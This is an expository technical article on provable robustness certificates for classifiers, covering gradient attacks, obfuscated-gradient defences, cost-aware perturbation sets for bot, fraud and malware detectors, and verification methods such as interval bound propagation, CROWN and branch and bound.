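# Provable robustness certificates for images and for discrete features

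## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's decision on a particular input stays the same under every change an adversary is allowed to make to that input. A classifier is a program, usually trained on labelled examples, that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by what they show, payments into fraudulent and honest, or social-media accounts into bots and people. Most certificates come from research on images, where the changes are slight shifts in pixel values. This approach is harder to apply to text, program files and tables of account data, because many small changes to them are impossible and the possible ones take effort or money.

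Most classifiers use scores to decide. A two-class classifier, such as a bot detector, computes a number $f(x)$ from the input $x$ and outputs "bot" if it is above zero and "not bot" otherwise. With more classes, the classifier computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores or, with two classes, the distance of $f(x)$ from zero. To change the decision, an adversary has to change the input enough to eliminate the margin.

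Spammers were altering emails to evade filters before anyone used similar attacks on neural networks, according to *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the later systematic study of these attacks to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues evaded trained classifiers by solving a minimisation problem for the input, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group coined the name "adversarial example" for an input that looks the same as a legitimate one to a person but that the model gets wrong.

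These are evasion attacks, which happen at test time. The adversary alters only the input to a classifier that has already been trained. A certificate against evasion gives no protection against someone who corrupts the training data, plants a backdoor in the model or steals it.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a neural network requires a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is large when the model does badly on input $x$ with true class $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, pixel by pixel, whether a little more or a little less brightness would make the model do worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that needs a single gradient computation. It moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

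$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a small neural network to 89.4%.

One step assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line, which for a neural network is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and looks again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it at a random point of the allowed region around $x$, take a step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient, pull the result back to the nearest allowed point if it has strayed outside, and repeat:

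$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is the projection that keeps changes within that set. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the method as the standard benchmark attack.

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on the examples that this attack produces, a defence called adversarial training. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. To check whether a better attack might exist, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient searches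 on those images, but they concede that an isolated bad point could still exist that no run came near. The 46% is therefore an upper estimate of the network's accuracy against a perfect adversary.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

When projected gradient descent fails against a network, there may be no adversarial example in the region, or the search may have missed one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an adversary with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

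Suppose a defender cleans up each image with a filter $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$, and the filter has no usable derivative. An ordinary gradient attack on $f(g(x))$ fails. But the filter returns nearly the image it received, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can run the real filter when computing the output and ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack. Against defences that add randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws.

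With such repairs they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, measured without the adversarial training that some of them added. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what its inventors had reported. Testing can therefore give reliable results, but the original evaluations of the broken defences had looked convincing too, and a reader of the nine papers had no sure way to tell which evaluations to trust.

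Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of hidden gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or random guessing that finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases of hidden gradients, so passing the checklist does not prove robustness. Because an attacker needs only one successful attack, a defender has to show that none exists, which a finite list of failed attacks cannot do.

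### A statement about every allowed change

The case study by Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR papers that did offer proofs. In one of them, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can push its test error above 35%. The proof therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least 65% against any such attack. Mądry and colleagues measured a higher accuracy, 89%, on the same digits, but a stronger attack could lower that figure.

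Write $F(x)$ for the class that the classifier assigns to $x$, and $\mathcal{S}(x)$ for the perturbation set, meaning all the inputs into which the adversary is allowed to turn $x$. A certificate at $x$ proves that

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{S}(x).$$

The certificate holds whether an adversary follows gradients, guesses at random, searches exhaustively or uses a method not yet invented, because every attack must end at some point of $\mathcal{S}(x)$ and the proof covers all of them. Hein and Andriushchenko, who gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs, point out that theirs also hold for sensor noise, where there is no adversary.

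*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) says that earlier work on provable robustness "exclusively focuses on robustness to gradient-based attacks", which is wrong if taken literally. The proofs did inherit the shape of their perturbation set from gradient attacks. This set is nearly always a norm ball, which contains all inputs within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, as measured by a norm. The common norms are L2, the Euclidean length of the change; L-infinity, the largest absolute change to any single feature; and L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all features. Kulynych and colleagues are right to criticize the norm ball, because it was first used to approximate changes too small to notice and describes poorly what the owner of a bot account can do.

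### The linear classifier

For one family of models the proof takes a few lines. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with the sign of the score deciding the class. Adding a change $\delta$ to the input moves the score by exactly $w \cdot \delta$, wherever $x$ lies. The most that a change of size 1 can move it is the dual norm of the weights, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as

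$$\|w\|_* = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le 1} |w \cdot \delta|.$$

A change of size $\|\delta\|$ can therefore move the score by at most $\|w\|_* \|\delta\|$. To flip the decision the adversary has to move it by at least $|f(x)|$, so every successful change satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \ge r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

Some direction attains the maximum in the definition of the dual norm, and a change of size $r(x)$ in that direction, with the right sign, brings the score to zero. No change smaller than $r(x)$ flips the decision, but some change slightly larger does, so the bound is exact.

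L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. Suppose the weights are $(3, 4)$ and an input has score 2.

| Adversary's norm | Dual norm of the weights | Radius | Change that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ | $2/5 = 0.4$ | $(-0.24, -0.32)$ |
| L-infinity | $3 + 4 = 7$ | $2/7 \approx 0.29$ | $(-2/7, -2/7)$ |
| L1 | $\max(3, 4) = 4$ | $2/4 = 0.5$ | $(0, -0.5)$ |

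All three rows describe the same classifier at the same input, so 0.5 does not indicate more robustness than 0.29. Under L-infinity, the strongest attack changes both features by the full radius. Under L1, the changes to the two features must add up to no more than the radius, so the strongest attack changes only the feature with the largest weight.

With more than two classes, Hein and Andriushchenko apply the same formula to the predicted class and each rival class, using the difference between their scores and the difference between their weight vectors, and keep the smallest result.

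The L-infinity row also explains much of the weakness of image classifiers. With $n$ pixels and an average weight of magnitude $m$, the dual norm is $mn$, so for a given score the radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score. For a linear model, their one-step attack finds the worst change in the L-infinity ball. On a linear model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, the attack raised the error to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Since no attack in that ball can do better, only about 1% of the digits can be certified for this model at that size.

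### Cost, radius and certified accuracy

The minimal adversarial cost at an input is the lowest cost of any allowed change that alters the decision. When cost is the size of the change, it is the distance to the nearest input of another class, which is 0.4 in the L2 example above. For most models nobody can compute it directly, but attacks give upper bounds and certificates give lower bounds. An attack that succeeds with a change of length 0.6 proves that the minimal cost is at most 0.6, and a certificate for all changes up to 0.25 proves that it is at least 0.25. The gap between the bounds may come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and it is impossible to tell which from the two numbers alone.

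A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input for which an allowed change alters the decision. Soundness is easy to lose. For a nonlinear model it is tempting to put the gradient at $x$ in place of the weights in the linear formula, and Kulynych and colleagues do so to speed up a search, with the warning that the result can overestimate the distance. Take the one-dimensional score $f(t) = 1 - t^2$ at $t = 0.5$. The score is 0.75 and the slope has magnitude 1, which suggests a radius of 0.75, yet the score reaches zero at $t = 1$, only 0.5 away. Hein and Andriushchenko divide by the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around the input, and limit the claim to that ball. With the best choice of ball this gives about 0.41 in the example, which is smaller than the truth and therefore safe. (Soundness on paper does not rule out bugs in the program that carries out the proof.)

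A method is complete if, given enough time, it either certifies the input or finds an allowed change that alters the decision. The linear formula is both sound and complete. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK* that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The running time of every known complete method can therefore become impractically long as the network grows. The practical solution is to relax the problem, replacing it with an easier one that allows more changes than the adversary can make. A method that does this will sometimes decline to certify an input that is in fact safe, so a refusal is not evidence of an attack. Li and colleagues also include probabilistic methods, which may wrongly certify an input with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

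The certified radius at a given input is the largest size of change for which the proof holds. (Brau and colleagues call this number the certificate.) It differs from input to input, so papers summarise it as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. A certified accuracy is meaningful only with its norm and radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 12% at a radius of 3, using the best of its models for each radius. A radius of 1 allows a single pixel to change by its whole range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels to change by 8 steps each.

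The definition includes the words "classifies correctly" because the certificate alone proves only that the decision is stable. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has an unlimited radius everywhere, but its certified accuracy is only the share of test inputs for which that answer is right. Correctness can be checked on a labelled test set but not in a deployed system, which has no labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that in deployment, an input that an adversary altered before it arrived can receive a valid certificate for the wrong class.

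## Writing down what the adversary can change and at what price

A certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set, so researchers must choose that set before proving anything. Most who work on images use a norm ball without justifying the choice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that the resulting papers on defences did not address a specific security problem. They asked for at least one realistic attacker who would be bound by the stated rules.

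When the classifier is a bot, fraud or malware detector, a norm ball rests on five assumptions:

- every point in the ball is an input that could occur;
- a small change leaves the true class as it was;
- a change of a given size costs the same whichever feature it affects;
- raising a feature costs as much as lowering it;
- each feature can change without affecting the others.

Images come close to meeting most of these conditions. Tables of account data fail to meet any except the second, which holds for a bot account even when the change is large.

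### Inputs that cannot exist

A feasible example is a feature vector that a real object, such as an account, a payment or a working program, could produce. Nearly every grid of pixel values is a valid image, even if it shows only noise, but an account can't have sent 2.5 replies and a payment can't have a negative amount. Rounding and clipping fix these values, but categorical features need more thought.

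Models calculate with numbers, so developers usually convert categories by one-hot encoding, which represents a category as a vector with a 1 in that category's position and 0 elsewhere. If a payment card can be of four types, the second type becomes $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, treat such a vector as invalid unless exactly one entry is 1 and the rest are 0.

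Switching from the second card type, $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, to the third gives $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. Two entries change by 1 each, so the change has size 2 in L0 and L1, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ in L2 and 1 in L-infinity. Every other card type is equally far away, so an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around the original vector contains no other valid encoding. The rest of the ball consists of blends such as $(0.05, 0.95, 0, 0)$, which Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, liken to a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. A certificate for this ball is correct, but the only changes it covers are to card types that do not exist, so it gives no protection against a fraudster who uses another card.

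### Large changes that leave a bot a bot

Image researchers keep the perturbation ball small partly to preserve the true class, since a 3 with enough altered pixels becomes an 8. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines balls large enough to contain inputs of another class. A classifier that keeps its decision throughout such a ball misclassifies those inputs, and a certificate for the ball guarantees these errors.

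An account is a bot if a program runs it, and as Kulynych and colleagues point out, changing the account's features does not alter that. The true class therefore sets no upper limit on the changes worth certifying. The adversary's wish to go unnoticed does not set a clear limit either. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) ask whether raising a fraudulent $200 payment to $201, or sending it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone, would count as imperceptible. They also ask why a defender should care about imperceptibility, when a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector does more damage. They propose to limit the adversary by cost instead, and they count any feasible change within the budget as a threat, even one that alters the true class.

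Some attackers who alter images or video have no reason to keep their changes small. According to Gilmer and colleagues, people who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers tolerate these changes. A malware author has even more freedom, since the altered file only has to keep working.

### Unequal prices and one-way changes

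A spammer pays less for a new domain name than for a new hosting server. A malware author can remove a digital signature from a file far more easily than add one from Microsoft. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) use both cases in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* to argue that norms are a poor measure of how expensive or difficult a change is for an attacker. They construct an example with four data points and a decision boundary that protects three of them against every change within an L-infinity square. The realistic changes to each point instead form a rectangle that extends further along one feature than the other and further up than down, and these changes defeat the boundary on two of the four points. A boundary fitted to the rectangles protects all four.

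For their bot detector, Kulynych and colleagues found that online services at the time charged about $2 for a ghost-written tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. A weighted norm, which multiplies each feature's change by its price, can represent this difference, but not a difference in price between increasing and decreasing the same feature, because every norm assigns $\delta$ and $-\delta$ the same size.

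Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, write the prices for each feature into a cost matrix instead. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the price of changing the feature from value $j$ to value $k$. Staying put is free, the two directions may differ, and an impossible change has infinite cost. Anyone can open a new Gmail address, for instance, but one provider in their data no longer accepts new users, so nobody can switch to it. Suppose a count has three levels, and the adversary can raise it for $5 a level but never lower it. Its matrix is

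$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 & 10 \\ \infty & 0 & 5 \\ \infty & \infty & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the adversary cannot change a feature, every off-diagonal entry in that feature's cost matrix is $\infty$. The cost of a whole attack is the sum over the features, $c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i)$. This sum is too high when one purchase changes several features, as when a new phone changes both the device and the operating system.

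### Features that change together

In loan records, the monthly instalment follows from the amount borrowed, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

$$\text{instalment} = \text{amount} \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}.$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month costs $332.14 a month over 36 months and $222.44 over 60. A borrower who asks for the longer term therefore changes both the term and the instalment, and a lender can reject a record with the new term and the old instalment before running any model on it. The borrower cannot change other fields, such as those from a credit bureau.

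Zeng and colleagues measured how much these rules matter by attacking a small neural network trained on loan data from the lending platform Lending Club. The attack followed the gradient and could move each scaled feature by at most 0.1. When they ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful evasions remained. Recalculating the instalment after every step raised the average to 2,071.0, and also freezing the fields that a borrower cannot edit raised it to 2,832.3. The freeze left the attacker fewer options, but the share of records that obeyed all the rules rose from 78% to 100%, so it probably helped by stopping the attack from wasting changes on invalid records.

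On IEEE-CIS, a set of online payments, the same three procedures gave 0, 93.7 and 4.3 evasions. Here the repair restored valid one-hot vectors. Freezing the fields outside the attacker's control removed most of the successes, which Zeng and colleagues explain by the model's reliance mainly on features the attacker cannot change. Their limit of 0.1 also rules out every change of category. The original entry can fall only to 0.9 and the others can rise only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original. The 93.7 evasions must therefore have come from numerical features, and the experiment does not measure what an attacker could gain by using a different card.

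Many dependencies between features have no written formula. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that packet counts constrain byte counts in network traffic, but all five attacks it compares ignore such limits. Kulynych and colleagues dropped three features from their bot data, including the ratio of favourites to tweets, because without the original tweets they could not work out how other changes would affect those features. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets the attacker alter every feature in network-intrusion data and leaves rules on mutability, type, range and combinations to future work.

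Another option is to learn the rules from data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA, an attack that mines a dataset for rules about which values may occur together and then repairs any adversarial example that breaks them. If a mined rule is wrong, the attack only misses some evasions, but the error is serious for a certificate because an adversary may be able to produce a combination that nobody has recorded, and the proof would not cover it.

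### From feature vectors to real objects

A malware author edits a program, and the detector computes features from the edited program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this step as a function $\varphi$ that turns an object $z$ into a feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$. For images, the distinction between object and feature vector hardly matters, because someone who can set every pixel can produce any vector. For software, $\varphi$ usually has no inverse, so an attacker who knows which feature vector would evade the detector may still be unable to write a program that has it.

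Pierazzi and colleagues sort the limits on real edits into four kinds. The attacker needs tools that can make the edit. The edited object has to keep its function, which for a program means passing tests of its behaviour. It has to look plausible to a human analyst. Finally, the edit has to survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these conditions changes further features. A call to a system function, for example, needs valid parameters and imported libraries, which may show up as features of their own. If the attacker aims for $x + \delta$, the edited program $z'$ therefore has

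$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side-effect features. They can move the score either way, and the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance. The difficulty did not stop Pierazzi and colleagues from evading DREBIN, a detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an Android app contains. They copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and removed nothing, so the malicious function stayed intact. An app took a few minutes on average, and the attack also worked against a hardened version of the detector.

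Transplanting one piece of code can switch on many features at once, so a proof that changing any three features cannot alter the decision may not cover such a transplant.

### Why the set may be too large but not too small

Let $\mathcal{R}(x)$ be the set of feature vectors that the adversary can really produce from $x$, side effects included, and let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be the perturbation set in the certificate. Suppose that $\mathcal{R}(x) \subseteq \mathcal{S}(x)$ and that the classifier gives the same decision everywhere in $\mathcal{S}(x)$. Every $x'$ in $\mathcal{R}(x)$ also lies in $\mathcal{S}(x)$, so the decision is the same there too. The argument for costs is just as short:

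$$\min_{\substack{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x) \\ F(x') \ne F(x)}} c(x, x') \;\le\; \min_{\substack{x' \in \mathcal{R}(x) \\ F(x') \ne F(x)}} c(x, x'),$$

because adding candidates can never raise a minimum.

The defender may drop any rule that is hard to write down, because a proof that also covers fractional tweets, blended card types and impossible loans is still sound for the real ones. Pierazzi and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for objects, which says that an edit to an object can evade the classifier only if some feature vector within the feature-space constraints also evades it. Those constraints have to be loose enough to allow the edit's side effects.

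If an adversary alters an account in steps, and each step costs its length in some norm, then by the triangle inequality the total cost is at least the distance from start to finish. Kulynych and colleagues use this to show that a certified radius over a continuous space is also a lower bound on the cost of any sequence of real changes that evades the classifier. The bound can be very loose. The true minimal cost of evading their bot detector was up to 26 times the bound.

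Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the adversary's costs. Underestimating a cost enlarges the set of changes the adversary can afford, so robustness is harder to prove, but any proof still holds for the true costs.

If the set of allowed changes omits something the adversary can do, the certificate doesn't cover it. When Kulynych and colleagues calculated dollar costs, they let the adversary raise the number of tweets but not lower it, reasoning that one can hire people to write tweets but not to delete them. But a bot's owner can delete its tweets for free. If having fewer tweets makes the detector more likely to classify an account as human, the cheapest evasion costs less than they calculated.

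### Four changes and their prices

A small example lets the reader check all of this by hand. A detector flags an item with a score of 3.1 and would release it at a score of 0 or below. The adversary has four all-or-nothing changes available, and the effect and price of each do not depend on the others.

| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | $20 |
| B | 1.5 | $15 |
| C | 2.0 | $40 |
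| D | 0.8 | $5 |

Four yes/no choices give 16 combinations. No single change is enough, since even C lowers the score by only 2.0. Among the pairs only B and C succeed; A and C come closest to joining them, with a total of 3.0. Any three changes are enough. The six combinations that evade the detector are:

| Combination | Final score | Number of changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | −0.2 | 3 | $40 |
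| B, C | −0.4 | 2 | $55 |
| B, C, D | −1.2 | 3 | $60 |
| A, C, D | −0.7 | 3 | $65 |
| A, B, C | −1.4 | 3 | $75 |
| A, B, C, D | −2.2 | 4 | $80 |

The minimal adversarial cost is two if cost is the number of changes, and $40 if it is money. Different attacks achieve these minimums, so a defender who finds the attack with the fewest changes and adds up their prices gets $55, and would wrongly expect an adversary with $50 to fail. The exact certificates guarantee that no single change alters the decision and that no combination of changes costing less than $40 does.

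The perturbation set becomes larger if the adversary can buy any fraction of a change at the same fraction of its price. D lowers the score by 0.16 per dollar, B by 0.10, and A and C by 0.05. The adversary buys all of D and B for $20, which lowers the score by 2.3, and gets the remaining 0.8 from A for $16. The total of $36 is a valid lower bound on the true cost of $40. If the adversary can also repeat a change without limit, the best plan is to buy only D, and the bound drops to $3.1 / 0.16 \approx 19.38$ dollars. This is the dual-norm formula for a linear classifier, with each feature weighted by its price. The bound is still sound, but it is less than half the true cost.

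Leaving out a change makes the proof overstate robustness. If the defender forgets D, the cheapest remaining evasion is B and C together, so the proof appears to guarantee safety against any budget below $55, even though an adversary who knows about D can succeed with $40.

### What the specification has to settle

Before computing a certificate, the defender has to answer five questions. Here are the answers for the four-change example and for the bot detector with dollar prices.

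| Question | Four-change example | Bot detector of Kulynych and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which features can the adversary change? | A, B, C and D | Tweets, replies, likes per tweet, retweets per tweet |
| Which results are feasible? | All 16 combinations | Any increase, no decrease |
| What does a change cost? | $5 to $40, added up | $2 per tweet or reply, $0.025 per like or retweet |
| What is the budget? | Open; the detector is safe below $40 | Open; the search looks for the lowest cost |
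| What is the adversary's goal? | A score of 0 or below | A verdict of "not bot", with at least 50% or 75% confidence |

A sensible budget depends on what an evasion is worth to the adversary. The adversary's goal also affects how much the defender has to prove. A fraudster gains when the detector releases a fraudulent payment but not when it blocks an honest one, so only flagged payments need certificates.

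Gilmer and colleagues also ask where the adversary starts. One spammer may have to deliver a particular message, while another is content to deliver any. A certificate for an input covers changes to that input, which is what the defender needs against the first spammer. But someone who can open a hundred bot accounts and keep the ones the detector misses never has to alter a certified account.

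## Bounding a network over a box of pixel values

The L-infinity specification for an image classifier allows the adversary to change every pixel at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The perturbation set is a box in which each pixel ranges from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ independently of the others. Researchers usually give $\varepsilon$ in brightness steps, so 8/255 means 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

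Let $f_p$ be the score of the predicted class and $f_j$ the score of a rival. The decision is safe if the margin stays positive everywhere in the box:

$$\min_{x' \in \text{box}} \; \min_{j \ne p} \; \big(f_p(x') - f_j(x')\big) > 0.$$

For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula gives this minimum directly. A neural network has ReLU units between its linear layers, so its margin can be smallest anywhere in the box. A verifier (a program that computes certificates) therefore computes a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound certifies the input, but when the bound is negative, the true minimum may still be positive.

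A toy network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

When $x$ is positive, only the first unit is active, and when $x$ is negative, only the second is, so $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and lies between 0 and 1. If the margin is $1.5 - y$, it never falls below 0.5, so the decision is safe over the whole range. A verifier has to prove this without plotting the function, because plotting is impossible for a network with thousands of inputs.

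### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method is to push the box through the network one layer at a time. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call it "arguably the simplest incomplete verifier". At each layer, interval bound propagation (IBP) stores a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs lie in

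$$Wm + b \;\pm\; |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then turns the interval $[l, u]$ into $[\max(l,0), \max(u,0)]$. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the toy network, $x$ and $-x$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$. After the ReLUs both intervals are $[0, 1]$, and their sum is $[0, 2]$. The bound on the margin is $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, so there is no certificate.

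Reaching $y = 2$ would require $x = 1$ for the first unit and $x = -1$ for the second. Each interval is correct by itself, but IBP does not track that both units depend on the same $x$. The error also grows with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's widened intervals.

### Replacing the ReLU by straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps the connection between units by expressing every bound as a function of the input. Suppose the value $z$ that enters a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If both ends are positive the unit returns $z$, and if both are negative it returns 0, so in either case it is already linear. Only an unstable unit, with $l < 0 < u$, needs an approximation, and two straight lines enclose it:

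$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper lines in the toy network are $(x+1)/2$ for the first unit and $(1-x)/2$ for the second. Adding them gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

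The two occurrences of $x$ cancel, which intervals cannot achieve. The margin is at least 0.5, and the input is certified.

CROWN, a verifier from 2018, applies this to whole networks. It works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight that multiplies it. The result is a linear function $a \cdot x' + c$ that never exceeds the margin. Its lowest value over the box is $a \cdot x + c - \varepsilon \|a\|_1$, by the same argument as for the linear classifier.

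We can choose the slopes of the lower lines. To bound $y$ from below, take slope $\alpha_1$ for the first unit and $\alpha_2$ for the second, which gives $y \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x$. With slopes 1 and 0, the bound falls to −1 at $x = -1$, which is worse than the 0 from plain intervals. With equal slopes it is 0, the exact minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. The ascent can stop at any step because any allowed slopes give a sound bound, even if it is loose.

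One tighter relaxation, semidefinite programming, also constrains products of the units' values, but it takes far longer to solve and is hard to use on deep networks.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into two smaller ones and bound each. Suppose it splits the toy network's input range at 0. On the right half, $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $-x$ in $[-1, 0]$, so the second unit returns 0 and $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$. The left half gives the same result with the units exchanged. Plain intervals now prove that $y \le 1$, which certifies the input without any linear relaxation.

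Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the current region and runs an attack there. If the bound is positive, the region needs no further work. If the attack finds a counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and continues with both parts. It certifies the input once every remaining region has a positive bound.

Cutting the input range works for networks with a handful of inputs, but an image has thousands. De Palma and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to split a ReLU into its two linear pieces. One branch covers $z \ge 0$ and the other covers $z \le 0$. For a unit deep in the network, this constraint cuts the box at an angle, so the remaining region is no longer a box. β-CROWN adds the constraint to the linear bound with a multiplier $\beta$, which it optimises to raise the bound.

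After enough splits, no unstable units remain, so the network is linear on each region and linear programming can find the exact minimum there. The method is therefore complete, at least in exact arithmetic, but $k$ unstable units can produce up to $2^k$ regions.

### Why exact verification is hard

De Palma and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with proving that exact verification is NP-hard. A method that always avoided this growth would therefore also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. One of these problems is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

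VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, has a benchmark that turns such formulas into networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses becomes a network with $v$ inputs, one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ ReLU units and two outputs. The first output checks the formula, and the second rejects any input that is not 0 or 1. The following construction has the same number of units and shows how this can work.

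Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" gets one unit,

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - (1 - b) - c\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c).$$

It equals 1 when $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the only choice that violates the clause, and 0 for the other seven choices. The first output is $y_1 = 1 - \sum h$, summed over all clauses. On inputs of 0s and 1s, $y_1 \ge 1$ holds exactly when every clause is satisfied.

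But the verifier works with a box, where each input can be any number from 0 to 1. If every input is 0.5, each clause unit receives $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and returns 0, so $y_1 = 1$ even for a formula that nobody can satisfy. The second output has to exclude this point. It uses two units for each variable:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \Big( \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}) \Big).$$

Each term rises from 0 at $x_i = 0$ to 0.5 in the middle and falls back to 0 at $x_i = 1$. The condition $y_2 \le 0$ therefore holds only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some point in the box gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. A verifier that can always decide whether such a point exists can therefore also solve 3-SAT.

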